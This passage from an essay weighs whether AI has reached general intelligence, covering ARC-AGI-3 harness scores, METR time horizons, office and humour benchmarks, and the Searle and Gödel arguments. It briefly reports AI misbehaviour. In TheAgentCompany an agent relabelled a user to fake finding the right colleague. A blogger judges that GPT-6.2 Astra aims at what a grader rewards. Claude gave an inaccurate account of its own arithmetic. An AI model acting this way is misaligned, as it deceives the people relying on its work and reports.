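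*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of general intelligence, warns that a test built tightly around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general ability. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems. A person who understood the rule could also draw a new example or spot a mistake in someone else's. This resembles Minsky's view that someone who knows a thing in only one way doesn't really understand it.

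These doubts are reasons not to equate 98.5% with human ability, but they don't justify dismissing the scores, because the puzzles in the hidden sets are new and the models have to find the rules.

### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. According to ARC Prize, a hidden set of games prevents memorising.

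A machine's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. Under the rule at the test's launch, the score for a level was the human baseline divided by the machine's number of actions, squared and capped at 100%. If people took 10 actions, a machine that took 20 would get 25%, and one that took 100 through trial and error would get 1%.

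In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that this was nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference lies in the software around the model, which researchers call a harness. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless this software sends it back. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and its hidden reasoning is lost after each request. In the other set-up, the provider adapter, OpenAI's own software keeps the hidden reasoning and compresses the history when it gets too long.

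ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous numbers also come from different effort settings, each the best for its set-up. Effort hardly matters with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning inside the adapter than with maximum reasoning outside it. Keeping its earlier results helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. On the runs that both set-ups solved, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

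In July, OpenAI had already made this argument for the earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compression, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's overall result as 38.3%. Chollet acknowledged that different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and costs clearly.

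The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies, and it changes the ranking. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard set-up with 81.2%. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a machine with a person, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize partly disagrees, because it believes a future general intelligence should manage under the standard conditions.

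With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. The result is strong evidence against the claim that neural networks always need far more experience than people, at least after their enormous training is finished. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize admits that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It plans to release a fourth version of the benchmark, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

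### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, the organisation that investigated the pace of research at Anthropic, tests models on tasks closer to ordinary work. It collects tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and times skilled people on each one. It then has a model attempt them all and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes.

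The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task for a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At an 80% chance of success, *t* = *h*/4^(1/*k*). If *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a smaller *k* makes the curve flatter and the gap wider. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. On the same curve, the model would have about a 95% chance of success on two-minute tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks.

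An 80% success rate is still low for most employers. If a project consists of ten tasks that must all succeed, a model that gets each task right 80% of the time finishes the project about one time in nine. To finish four projects out of five, it has to get each task right about 98% of the time, unless someone catches its mistakes.

The horizons have grown very quickly. METR's January 2026 table gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Later measurements were much less certain. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. A correction to the method in March lowered the central estimate to about 12 hours.

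METR considers any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, mainly because few of them are long. Its suite contained 228 tasks in January, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR estimated the human time for many of these instead of measuring it. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there is also little evidence of the task length at which its success would drop to half. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". The stronger models released since then probably have longer horizons, but nobody can say how long.

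Unlike most jobs, the tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, and they don't require knowledge of a particular company or its customers.

### Minsky's list

Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Minsky denied making the prediction, so the list may not be his. It is still a good test of general ability, because it mixes book learning, manual work and dealing with other people, and no narrow system could do all five.

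Language models can explain a scene from *King Lear* line by line, but this is weak evidence that they can read, because their training text includes four centuries of commentary on Shakespeare. A new book is a better test. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues asked people who had read recently published novels to write pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false. The best model, GPT-4o, judged both claims correctly for 56% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is out of date, but the method is still the right one. There is no equally good test of the skills people value in reading Shakespeare, such as noticing what a character is hiding.

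Nobody seems to have published a success rate for a robot greasing a car it hasn't seen before. (Most modern cars have sealed joints that need little greasing, so there isn't much demand.) The nearest evidence comes from robots doing household and workshop tasks, and it varies enormously:

- The company Generalist reported in April 2026 that its GEN-1 model succeeded 99% of the time on average at tasks such as folding boxes, after about an hour of robot data for each task. Earlier models had managed 64%.
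- In December 2025 another company, Physical Intelligence, tried a set of chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a challenge, including washing a greasy frying pan and turning a sock the right way out. Its robots succeeded in about half of their attempts, after practice on each chore.
- In a 2025 contest with 50 longer household tasks in a simulated home, called the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the winning entry earned 26% of the possible credit.

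The companies reported the first two figures themselves. Robots have high success rates when they repeat short tasks they have practised, but lower rates when the task is longer or the surroundings change. This fits Moravec's paradox, though the gap is closing.

Minsky gave a harder example in *I want an anti-fad fad* in January 2011. He said that robotic vacuum cleaners were already pretty good but that no machine could make a bed, and he didn't think any robot had ever put a pillow into a pillowcase. He thought a contest would be fun, although everyone would probably lose. The pillowcase task is well chosen because both objects are soft, the pillowcase has to stay open while the pillow goes in, and neither looks the same twice. Company videos have since shown robots folding laundry and straightening bedclothes, but there seems to be no standard test for pillowcases, so nobody can give a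 reliable success rate.

### Office work and office politics

Researchers have tested AI on office work far more than on office politics. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests models on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied from their own work. Other professionals compare a model's result with a person's without knowing which is which. By December 2025, graders had rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than the person's in about 71% of comparisons. The tasks take a person around seven hours on average, and the model is given everything it needs at the start.

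AI agents did much worse on whole projects than on GDPval's tasks. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 freelance projects, half of which had taken a person more than 11 hours. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of them well enough for a client to accept. This comparison is more than a year old and the gap has probably narrowed, but it shows how much a well-defined brief helps.

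The newest figures come from OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a benchmark of real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. One assignment was to work out from expenditure reports what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Counting only questions that a model gets right every time is a sensible way to measure reliability, but the result can be interpreted in two ways. If every question were equally hard, Astra would be right about 91% of the time on each attempt, since 0.91^5 is about 0.62. If the questions differ a lot in difficulty, it may be almost perfect on most of them and almost always wrong on the others. The second pattern is more useful, provided that someone knows which questions Astra can answer reliably.

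Office politics depends on knowing who wants what, whom to trust and what people leave unsaid. The closest test of this is TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, in which language models play the colleagues. In the 2025 results, the best agent completed 30% of its tasks. One agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that person's name. That year Anthropic ran a more realistic test, letting a Claude model run a small shop in its office. Employees talked it into discounts, and it lost money. Later models are better at both kinds of task, but no test measures how a machine handles months of alliances and grudges among real colleagues.

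Jokes are easier to test, because people can rate them. In 2025 Zhikun Wu and colleagues compared internet meme captions written by people, by a model, and by people working with a model. The model's captions were the funniest on average, but people wrote the funniest individual captions. Another 2025 study, by researchers in Cardiff and Venice, found that models were good at recognising familiar puns, but their accuracy could fall to 20% when the researchers altered a pun so that it no longer worked. Models in 2025 could therefore write decent jokes but could not reliably tell whether something was a joke. No benchmark measures whether a model can pick the right moment to tell a joke in company.

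The last item on Minsky's list, having a fight, could mean an argument or a physical fight. Machines do well in formal arguments. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated online against another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. A quarrel between friends is different, because both have something to lose. Humanoid robots boxed each other in a tournament in Hangzhou in May 2025, but people steered them by remote control.

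### Has general intelligence arrived?

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. They pointed out that no person is an expert in everything or free from mistakes, so nobody should demand this of a machine. People judge one another to be generally intelligent from conversation and problem-solving, they argued, and language models now do both across more subjects than any individual can. Minsky's remark about experts in four or five fields supports their point that no person is an expert in everything. Their argument is strong if the standard is one ordinary person at a desk.

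Critics answer that an ordinary person's abilities are more even. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) divided the abilities that psychologists test in people into ten groups and compared models with a well-educated adult. GPT-5 reached 57% overall but scored zero for storing new memories, because it doesn't learn from one conversation to the next. That seems the most serious gap for a machine in a real job. Software can fill some of it by keeping notes. GPT-6 Astra's two scores show how much this can help, but remembering a game for a few hundred moves is much easier than learning a job over a year.

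*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warned in June that a system could exceed an educated adult on knowledge-heavy tasks and still be near the bottom on new puzzles. Within months the puzzles were no longer a good example, but the mismatch has appeared elsewhere. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and two independent groups had "full confidence" in it, though it still faces further scrutiny. The same month, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thought that it aims at whatever an automatic grader would reward. This is one blogger's judgement, but OpenAI's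 chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had claimed substantial improvements in understanding users' intentions.

OpenAI's and ARC Prize's definitions of AGI don't resolve the dispute. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that game scores don't show whether a model meets that definition, and that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, which, taken literally, includes physical tasks such as greasing a car. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

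Some people think no test score could settle whether a machine has general intelligence. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to people. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal. He said a brain can't do everything equally well, but given enough time and memory it can learn almost anything that a computer can compute. Hassabis's argument is stronger if "general" has its ordinary meaning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical objection in their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone*. They argued that no single level of ability brings sudden economic effects, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so it matters little when a machine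 reaches general intelligence.

Minsky also gave little weight to scores by themselves. When IBM was preparing its question-answering computer Watson to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, he told NOVA that matching five keywords might give a machine an 80% chance of the right answer "without understanding either the question or the answer". He wanted to see how the program worked before he would be impressed.

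## Understanding, creativity and consciousness

Minsky doubted that Watson would understand the questions it answered, but he was talking about one program and its methods. Many philosophers argue that all computers, however well they perform, lack something essential, such as creativity, understanding or consciousness.

These objections count against Minsky's expectation only if a machine without understanding, creativity or consciousness would fail at something people can do. A machine that did better than people at nearly all mental tasks would have surpassed human intelligence even if it understood nothing. Some of the objections imply a limit on what machines can do, while others could be true however well machines performed.

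### Can a machine do only what people tell it to do?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She thought it could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If this is true of all computers, a machine can never find anything that its programmers didn't already know how to find.

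In his 1982 essay, Minsky accepted that early programs were little more than lists of commands, and that programmers had to imagine everything the programs would do from one moment to the next. This changed in the late 1950s, when Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver. It looked for the difference between the current situation and the goal, then tried a method suited to that kind of difference. Newell and Simon's everyday example was a parent who has to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. If the car has a dead battery, the next difference is between a dead battery and a working one, which a repair shop can deal with. A programmer can tell such a program what sorts of things to try "without knowing in advance which would work".

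Minsky had seen this happen himself. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, recalled finding a small set of rules that could prove many of Euclid's theorems. In 1956 he worked through such rules by hand, as a computer would, on the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. Call the triangle ABC, with AB equal to AC. Many textbooks prove the theorem by drawing an extra line down the middle. Minsky's rules led to a shorter proof:

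1. To show that two angles are equal, find two triangles that contain them and show that the triangles have the same size and shape.
2. Compare the triangle ABC with ACB, which is the same triangle seen in a mirror.
3. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and the angle at A is the same in both.
4. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles match, and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

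Pappus of Alexandria had found this proof in the fourth century, but Minsky hadn't put it into the rules. One could object that Minsky deserves the credit because he supplied the rules. But a pupil who finds an unfamiliar proof also learned the rules from someone else, and the teacher doesn't get credit for the proof.

Rules like these work because they narrow the search. Minsky pointed out that trying things at random will eventually produce anything, but he didn't call a process intelligent if it takes "a million billion trillion years". The better programs worked by a kind of hill-climbing, so they could get stuck on a small peak. He wrote that nobody had found a completely general way to choose the best method, and that nobody expected to.

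More recent programs have gone well beyond what their designers knew. In 2016 AlphaGo won a game against Lee Sedol in which it played a move that its own network estimated a human player had about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. In 2025 DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions go back for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of this kind, which was based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969.

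AlphaEvolve did only what its designers told it to do in the sense that they instructed it to make changes and keep the ones that scored well. In this sense, Lovelace's objection doesn't imply any limit, because nobody had to know the new method to give the instruction. In her stronger sense, the objection is false.

Minsky thought that people misjudge creativity because they start with Einstein and Beethoven, before they can explain how ordinary people do ordinary things. He suggested that people may also like the mystery because heroes with special gifts make their own shortcomings seem excusable. His view that geniuses don't differ basically from other people may be right, but the examples above come from Go and mathematics, where a program can check whether it has succeeded. Composers have no such test. In the 2025 experiment with meme captions, the model did better on average, but people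 wrote the funniest captions.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that computers understand nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he distinguished weak AI, the claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He had no objection to weak AI.

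His example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Most people who hear the story will say that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could give the same answer, because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants.

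Searle imagined doing the program's job himself, in Chinese, which he couldn't read. He is locked in a room with a script, a story and some questions, all in Chinese, and doesn't know what any of them are. A set of rules in English tells him which symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. Eventually he gets so good at this that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument goes as follows:

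1. The man in the room carries out the program.
2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the same program has nothing that he lacks.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered people to be machines of a kind. He thought that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical workings, and that another machine with the same causal powers could understand too, even if it were made of different materials.

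Most critics attack the third step. Some argue that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle calls this the systems reply. He answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the man would only receive more symbols, some from the camera, without knowing where they came from. Even if the program simulated every nerve impulse in a Chinese speaker's brain, he said, the man could do the same with water pipes and valves, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

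Minsky's reply appeared in the same issue of the journal. He agreed that the man wouldn't understand Chinese, but argued that memorising the rules would split his mind into two parts, one of which only did routine work for the other. Each part, he said, would have its own experience, perhaps on a different time scale. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because a system can often do things that the system running it can't. For example, a computer chip has no chess rules built into it, but it can run a program that plays chess.

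Minsky also objected to the word "understanding", using the same comparison with life that he made to Horgan. He wrote that modern biology does not need a notion of "alive", and that a science of the mind would likewise replace "believe" and "mean" with better ideas. He jokingly imagined future scientists measuring belief on a scale where a thermostat scores 0.52, the best human scores 67.9, and the theoretical maximum is 3,600. He also asked how Searle would distinguish real intentions from counterfeit ones that produced exactly the same behaviour.

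Searle answered that even if a future science put people and thermostats on the same scale, people would still have beliefs in the present sense of the word and thermostats wouldn't. He accepted that parts of the mind may process symbols without understanding them, but argued that for a person to understand anything, some other part has to attach meanings to the symbols.

Neither Searle nor Minsky settled the matter. Searle was right that renaming understanding doesn't show that computers have it. But he didn't show that the memorised system has no understanding of its own, only that the man would not know about it if it did. Minsky gave no evidence that a second mind would exist.

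The size of a modern program makes the opinion of the man in Searle's Chinese room even less useful as evidence. Meta's largest Llama 3 model needs at least one multiplication for each of its 405 billion weights to write each token. At one multiplication a second, the man would take about 13,000 years to produce one token. He would have no more idea of the conversation than a nerve cell has of what a person is thinking. Searle would reply, fairly, that taking longer doesn't add any meaning.

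Searle's argument doesn't limit what machines can do, which is important for Minsky's expectation. It assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, and it would be unchanged if the rules produced better answers than any Chinese speaker could give, because the man would still not understand them. A machine could therefore diagnose illnesses, design bridges and prove theorems better than anyone, and on Searle's view still understand nothing. Searle accepted that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be irresistible to credit it with a mind until people learned that it was only running a program.

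For Minsky, understanding something means knowing it in several ways, and a machine that lacks this can get stuck when a problem changes. Tests can detect that failure, but no test of a machine's answers could detect a lack of understanding in Searle's sense.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel proves that minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Unlike Searle's argument, this one implies a limit on machines' performance. According to *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough, 1995), Penrose claimed that human reasoning must go beyond anything computable.

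Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. Suppose that a system F can do ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Then there is a statement about whole numbers that F can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel built a statement G that amounts to "F has no proof of G". If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, and so would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.

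Lucas and Penrose used the theorem roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a machine can do all the mathematics a human mathematician can do. Everything it can prove follows from some system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine can't prove its statement G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. She can therefore do something the machine can't, which contradicts the first step.

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if F is consistent*, and a machine working within F can prove this too. To go further, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Since F is supposed to be a complete description of her mathematical reasoning, she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists consistency first among the objections to Lucas.

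Even great logicians have been wrong about whether their own systems are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on what he took to be basic laws of logic. He did not suspect that one of them led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell pointed it out in a letter in 1902.

Lucas replied that when people find a contradiction they treat it as a mistake and correct it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. That is true of formal systems, but programmers can write a program that withdraws a claim when it leads to a contradiction. Minsky wrote in 1982 that most of what people know "already overflows with contradictions" and that they manage by being reasonably careful, so machines only have to be that careful too. Turing had said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". A machine that makes mistakes and corrects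 them isn't limited to the theorems of one consistent system.

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" to illustrate how the same limit applies to people. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so if he is consistent, he can't assert it. The sentence is then true, and everyone else can say so, but this doesn't show that they have a power of reasoning that Lucas lacks.

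Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, pointed out a second argument in Penrose's book that he found more interesting than the first, though most readers had ignored it. Here, a mathematician who is sure that her reasoning is sound supposes that she is the machine F. She can then work out a statement that must be true if she is F, but that F can't prove, even with this supposition added. Penrose concluded that she isn't F. Chalmers blamed her certainty instead, because a mind that is sure of its own soundness runs into a contradiction whether or not it is a machine. Chalmers's diagnosis is better because it also explains why the first argument fails.

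In 1951 Gödel concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. He hoped for the first, but he didn't claim that his theorem proved it. Penrose went further and looked for a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate. In a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, McCarthy (1995) wrote that he had no objection to new physics but didn't see why artificial intelligence needed it.

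### What the mathematics of 2025 and 2026 shows

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its language models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. This was enough for a gold medal, though a few contestants solved all six.

Research mathematics is a better test because nobody has a solution to copy, but results are easier to misreport. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's program Aristotle produced a new proof of another problem on the list, number 728, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof of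 the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude will be a far bigger result if it survives further scrutiny.

None of this refutes the formal argument of Lucas and Penrose, who claimed that each machine has at least one statement it can't prove, not that machines can't prove hard theorems. A proof written in Lean follows Lean's rules, which have their own Gödel statement. A person can argue that this statement is true if Lean's rules are consistent, but a language model can write out the same argument, so neither has an advantage.

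The results do weaken Penrose's wider claim that mathematical discovery requires an insight that no computation can supply. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to a statement that no whole number fails a certain calculation. Gödel's G has the same form, because it amounts to the claim that no whole number is the code for a proof of G. Mathematicians needed 167 years and a machine's help with the Riemann hypothesis, so people can't simply see the truth of such statements.

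A defender of Penrose could reply that the models got their insight from human proofs. This is a fair point about where the ability came from, but human mathematicians also learn from earlier proofs. Alpöge worked with Claude, so his result doesn't show what a machine could do alone.

### Minsky's missing ingredients

Minsky gave a general answer to these arguments in his 1994 article. He complained that philosophers write entire books to prove that machines can never feel or understand, and that every proof assumes what it sets out to prove, "the existence of some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He thought people shouldn't look for a single missing part, because human thought has many ingredients and every machine until then had lacked "dozens or hundreds of them".

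The accusation is partly fair to Searle, because understanding as he describes it makes no difference to the answers anyone gives. But he compared understanding to photosynthesis, a physical process that scientists can study, so he wasn't relying on magic. The accusation is less fair to Penrose, who named something he thought people could do and machines couldn't, although he assumed that people can know their own reasoning to be sound. It doesn't fit Dreyfus, since he predicted particular failures and was wrong about several of them.

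Minsky's evidence for many ingredients came partly from the brain. The index of one textbook had about 6,000 lines referring to hundreds of specialised structures. Damage to one of them can make a person forget the names of animals, and damage to another can prevent them from making long-range plans. He drew the same lesson from his work with Papert on robots that could see. One researcher tried to find the edges of objects, but other objects hid some edges, and some apparent edges were only decoration on a surface. Another tried to classify surfaces by texture and shading. Neither method worked well enough alone, so the researchers combined several.

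Combining methods helps a program recognise objects. If each of three methods succeeds 70% of the time and their failures are unrelated, at least one will succeed 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97% of the time. The program still has to work out which result to accept, and the gain shrinks if something such as poor light makes all three fail together. Minsky concluded that "the secret of intelligence is that there is no secret", though he admitted that even the improved robot was never really reliable.

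On his account, building an intelligent machine is a long list of jobs rather than an impossibility. This is a sensible view, but a long list can still take centuries, and he couldn't show that every item was possible. He also seems to have been wrong about how researchers would work through the list. He expected them to design different kinds of neural network for stories, shapes, causes and chains of reasoning. Instead, one general design, trained on enormous amounts of data, learned to handle text, pictures, computer code and mathematics. Such a network may well contain many mechanisms after training, which would support his view of the mind, but nobody had to design them one by one.

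### Does he pass over consciousness?

Critics can reasonably say that Minsky's list leaves out the most obvious ingredient, conscious experience. Besides detecting that a surface is red or a tooth is damaged, people see the red and feel the pain. In the mid-1990s Chalmers called explaining why such experience exists at all the "hard problem" of consciousness.

Minsky thought the word "consciousness" covered too many things to name one problem. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, a 1998 conversation, he called such words "suitcase-like jumbles of different ideas". According to Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, Minsky said that year that consciousness contains perhaps 40 or 50 mechanisms. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he described it as about 20 things people do when they get into trouble. The difference suggests he hadn't counted carefully. His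 example was a part of the brain that remembers a little of what other parts did in the last two or three minutes, so someone who is stuck can notice that they keep trying something that doesn't work.

This explains something that consciousness does, but not why doing it feels like anything. Minsky addressed that question in one of his recorded talks for Web of Stories, which is about explaining qualia, the felt qualities of experience, in terms of complicated processes. But he thought it was the wrong place to start, and that researchers should first find out what makes human thought so resourceful. The critics are right that his account is incomplete as a theory of the mind.

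The gap matters much less for his expectation about machines. If felt experience affects what people can do, machines without it should keep failing at some tasks, and researchers can look for those tasks. If it has no effect, a machine doesn't need it to match what people can do. A critic who claims that only a conscious machine could do certain things would have to name them. Whether a machine has experiences is important for other reasons, especially for whether people could harm it, and good test scores don't show whether it has them.

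### Could machines know themselves better than people do?

In his 1982 essay, Minsky suggested that machines could in principle have "even more and better consciousness than people have". By consciousness he meant knowledge of one's own mind. He thought people have very little of it and mostly guess at how they think. He compared the conscious mind to a senior executive who receives only summaries from the parts that do the work. A self-improving program of the kind he imagined, which would keep records of its own workings, would know far more about itself than people do about themselves.

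Psychologists have good evidence for the first half of this claim. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

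Current language models have a similar weakness. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools and found in human writing about addition, instead of the process they had traced.

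In October 2025 the company reported a more direct test. Researchers inserted the pattern for an idea into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the idea about 20% of the time. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but it is far less reliable than the kind Minsky had in mind.

Researchers can copy and inspect every number in a neural network while it runs, which nobody can do with a living brain. So far they have mostly used this access to study models from outside, and billions of numbers are hard to interpret. Minsky's claim is therefore plausible for machines that can read and use such records of themselves, but it isn't true of today's models.
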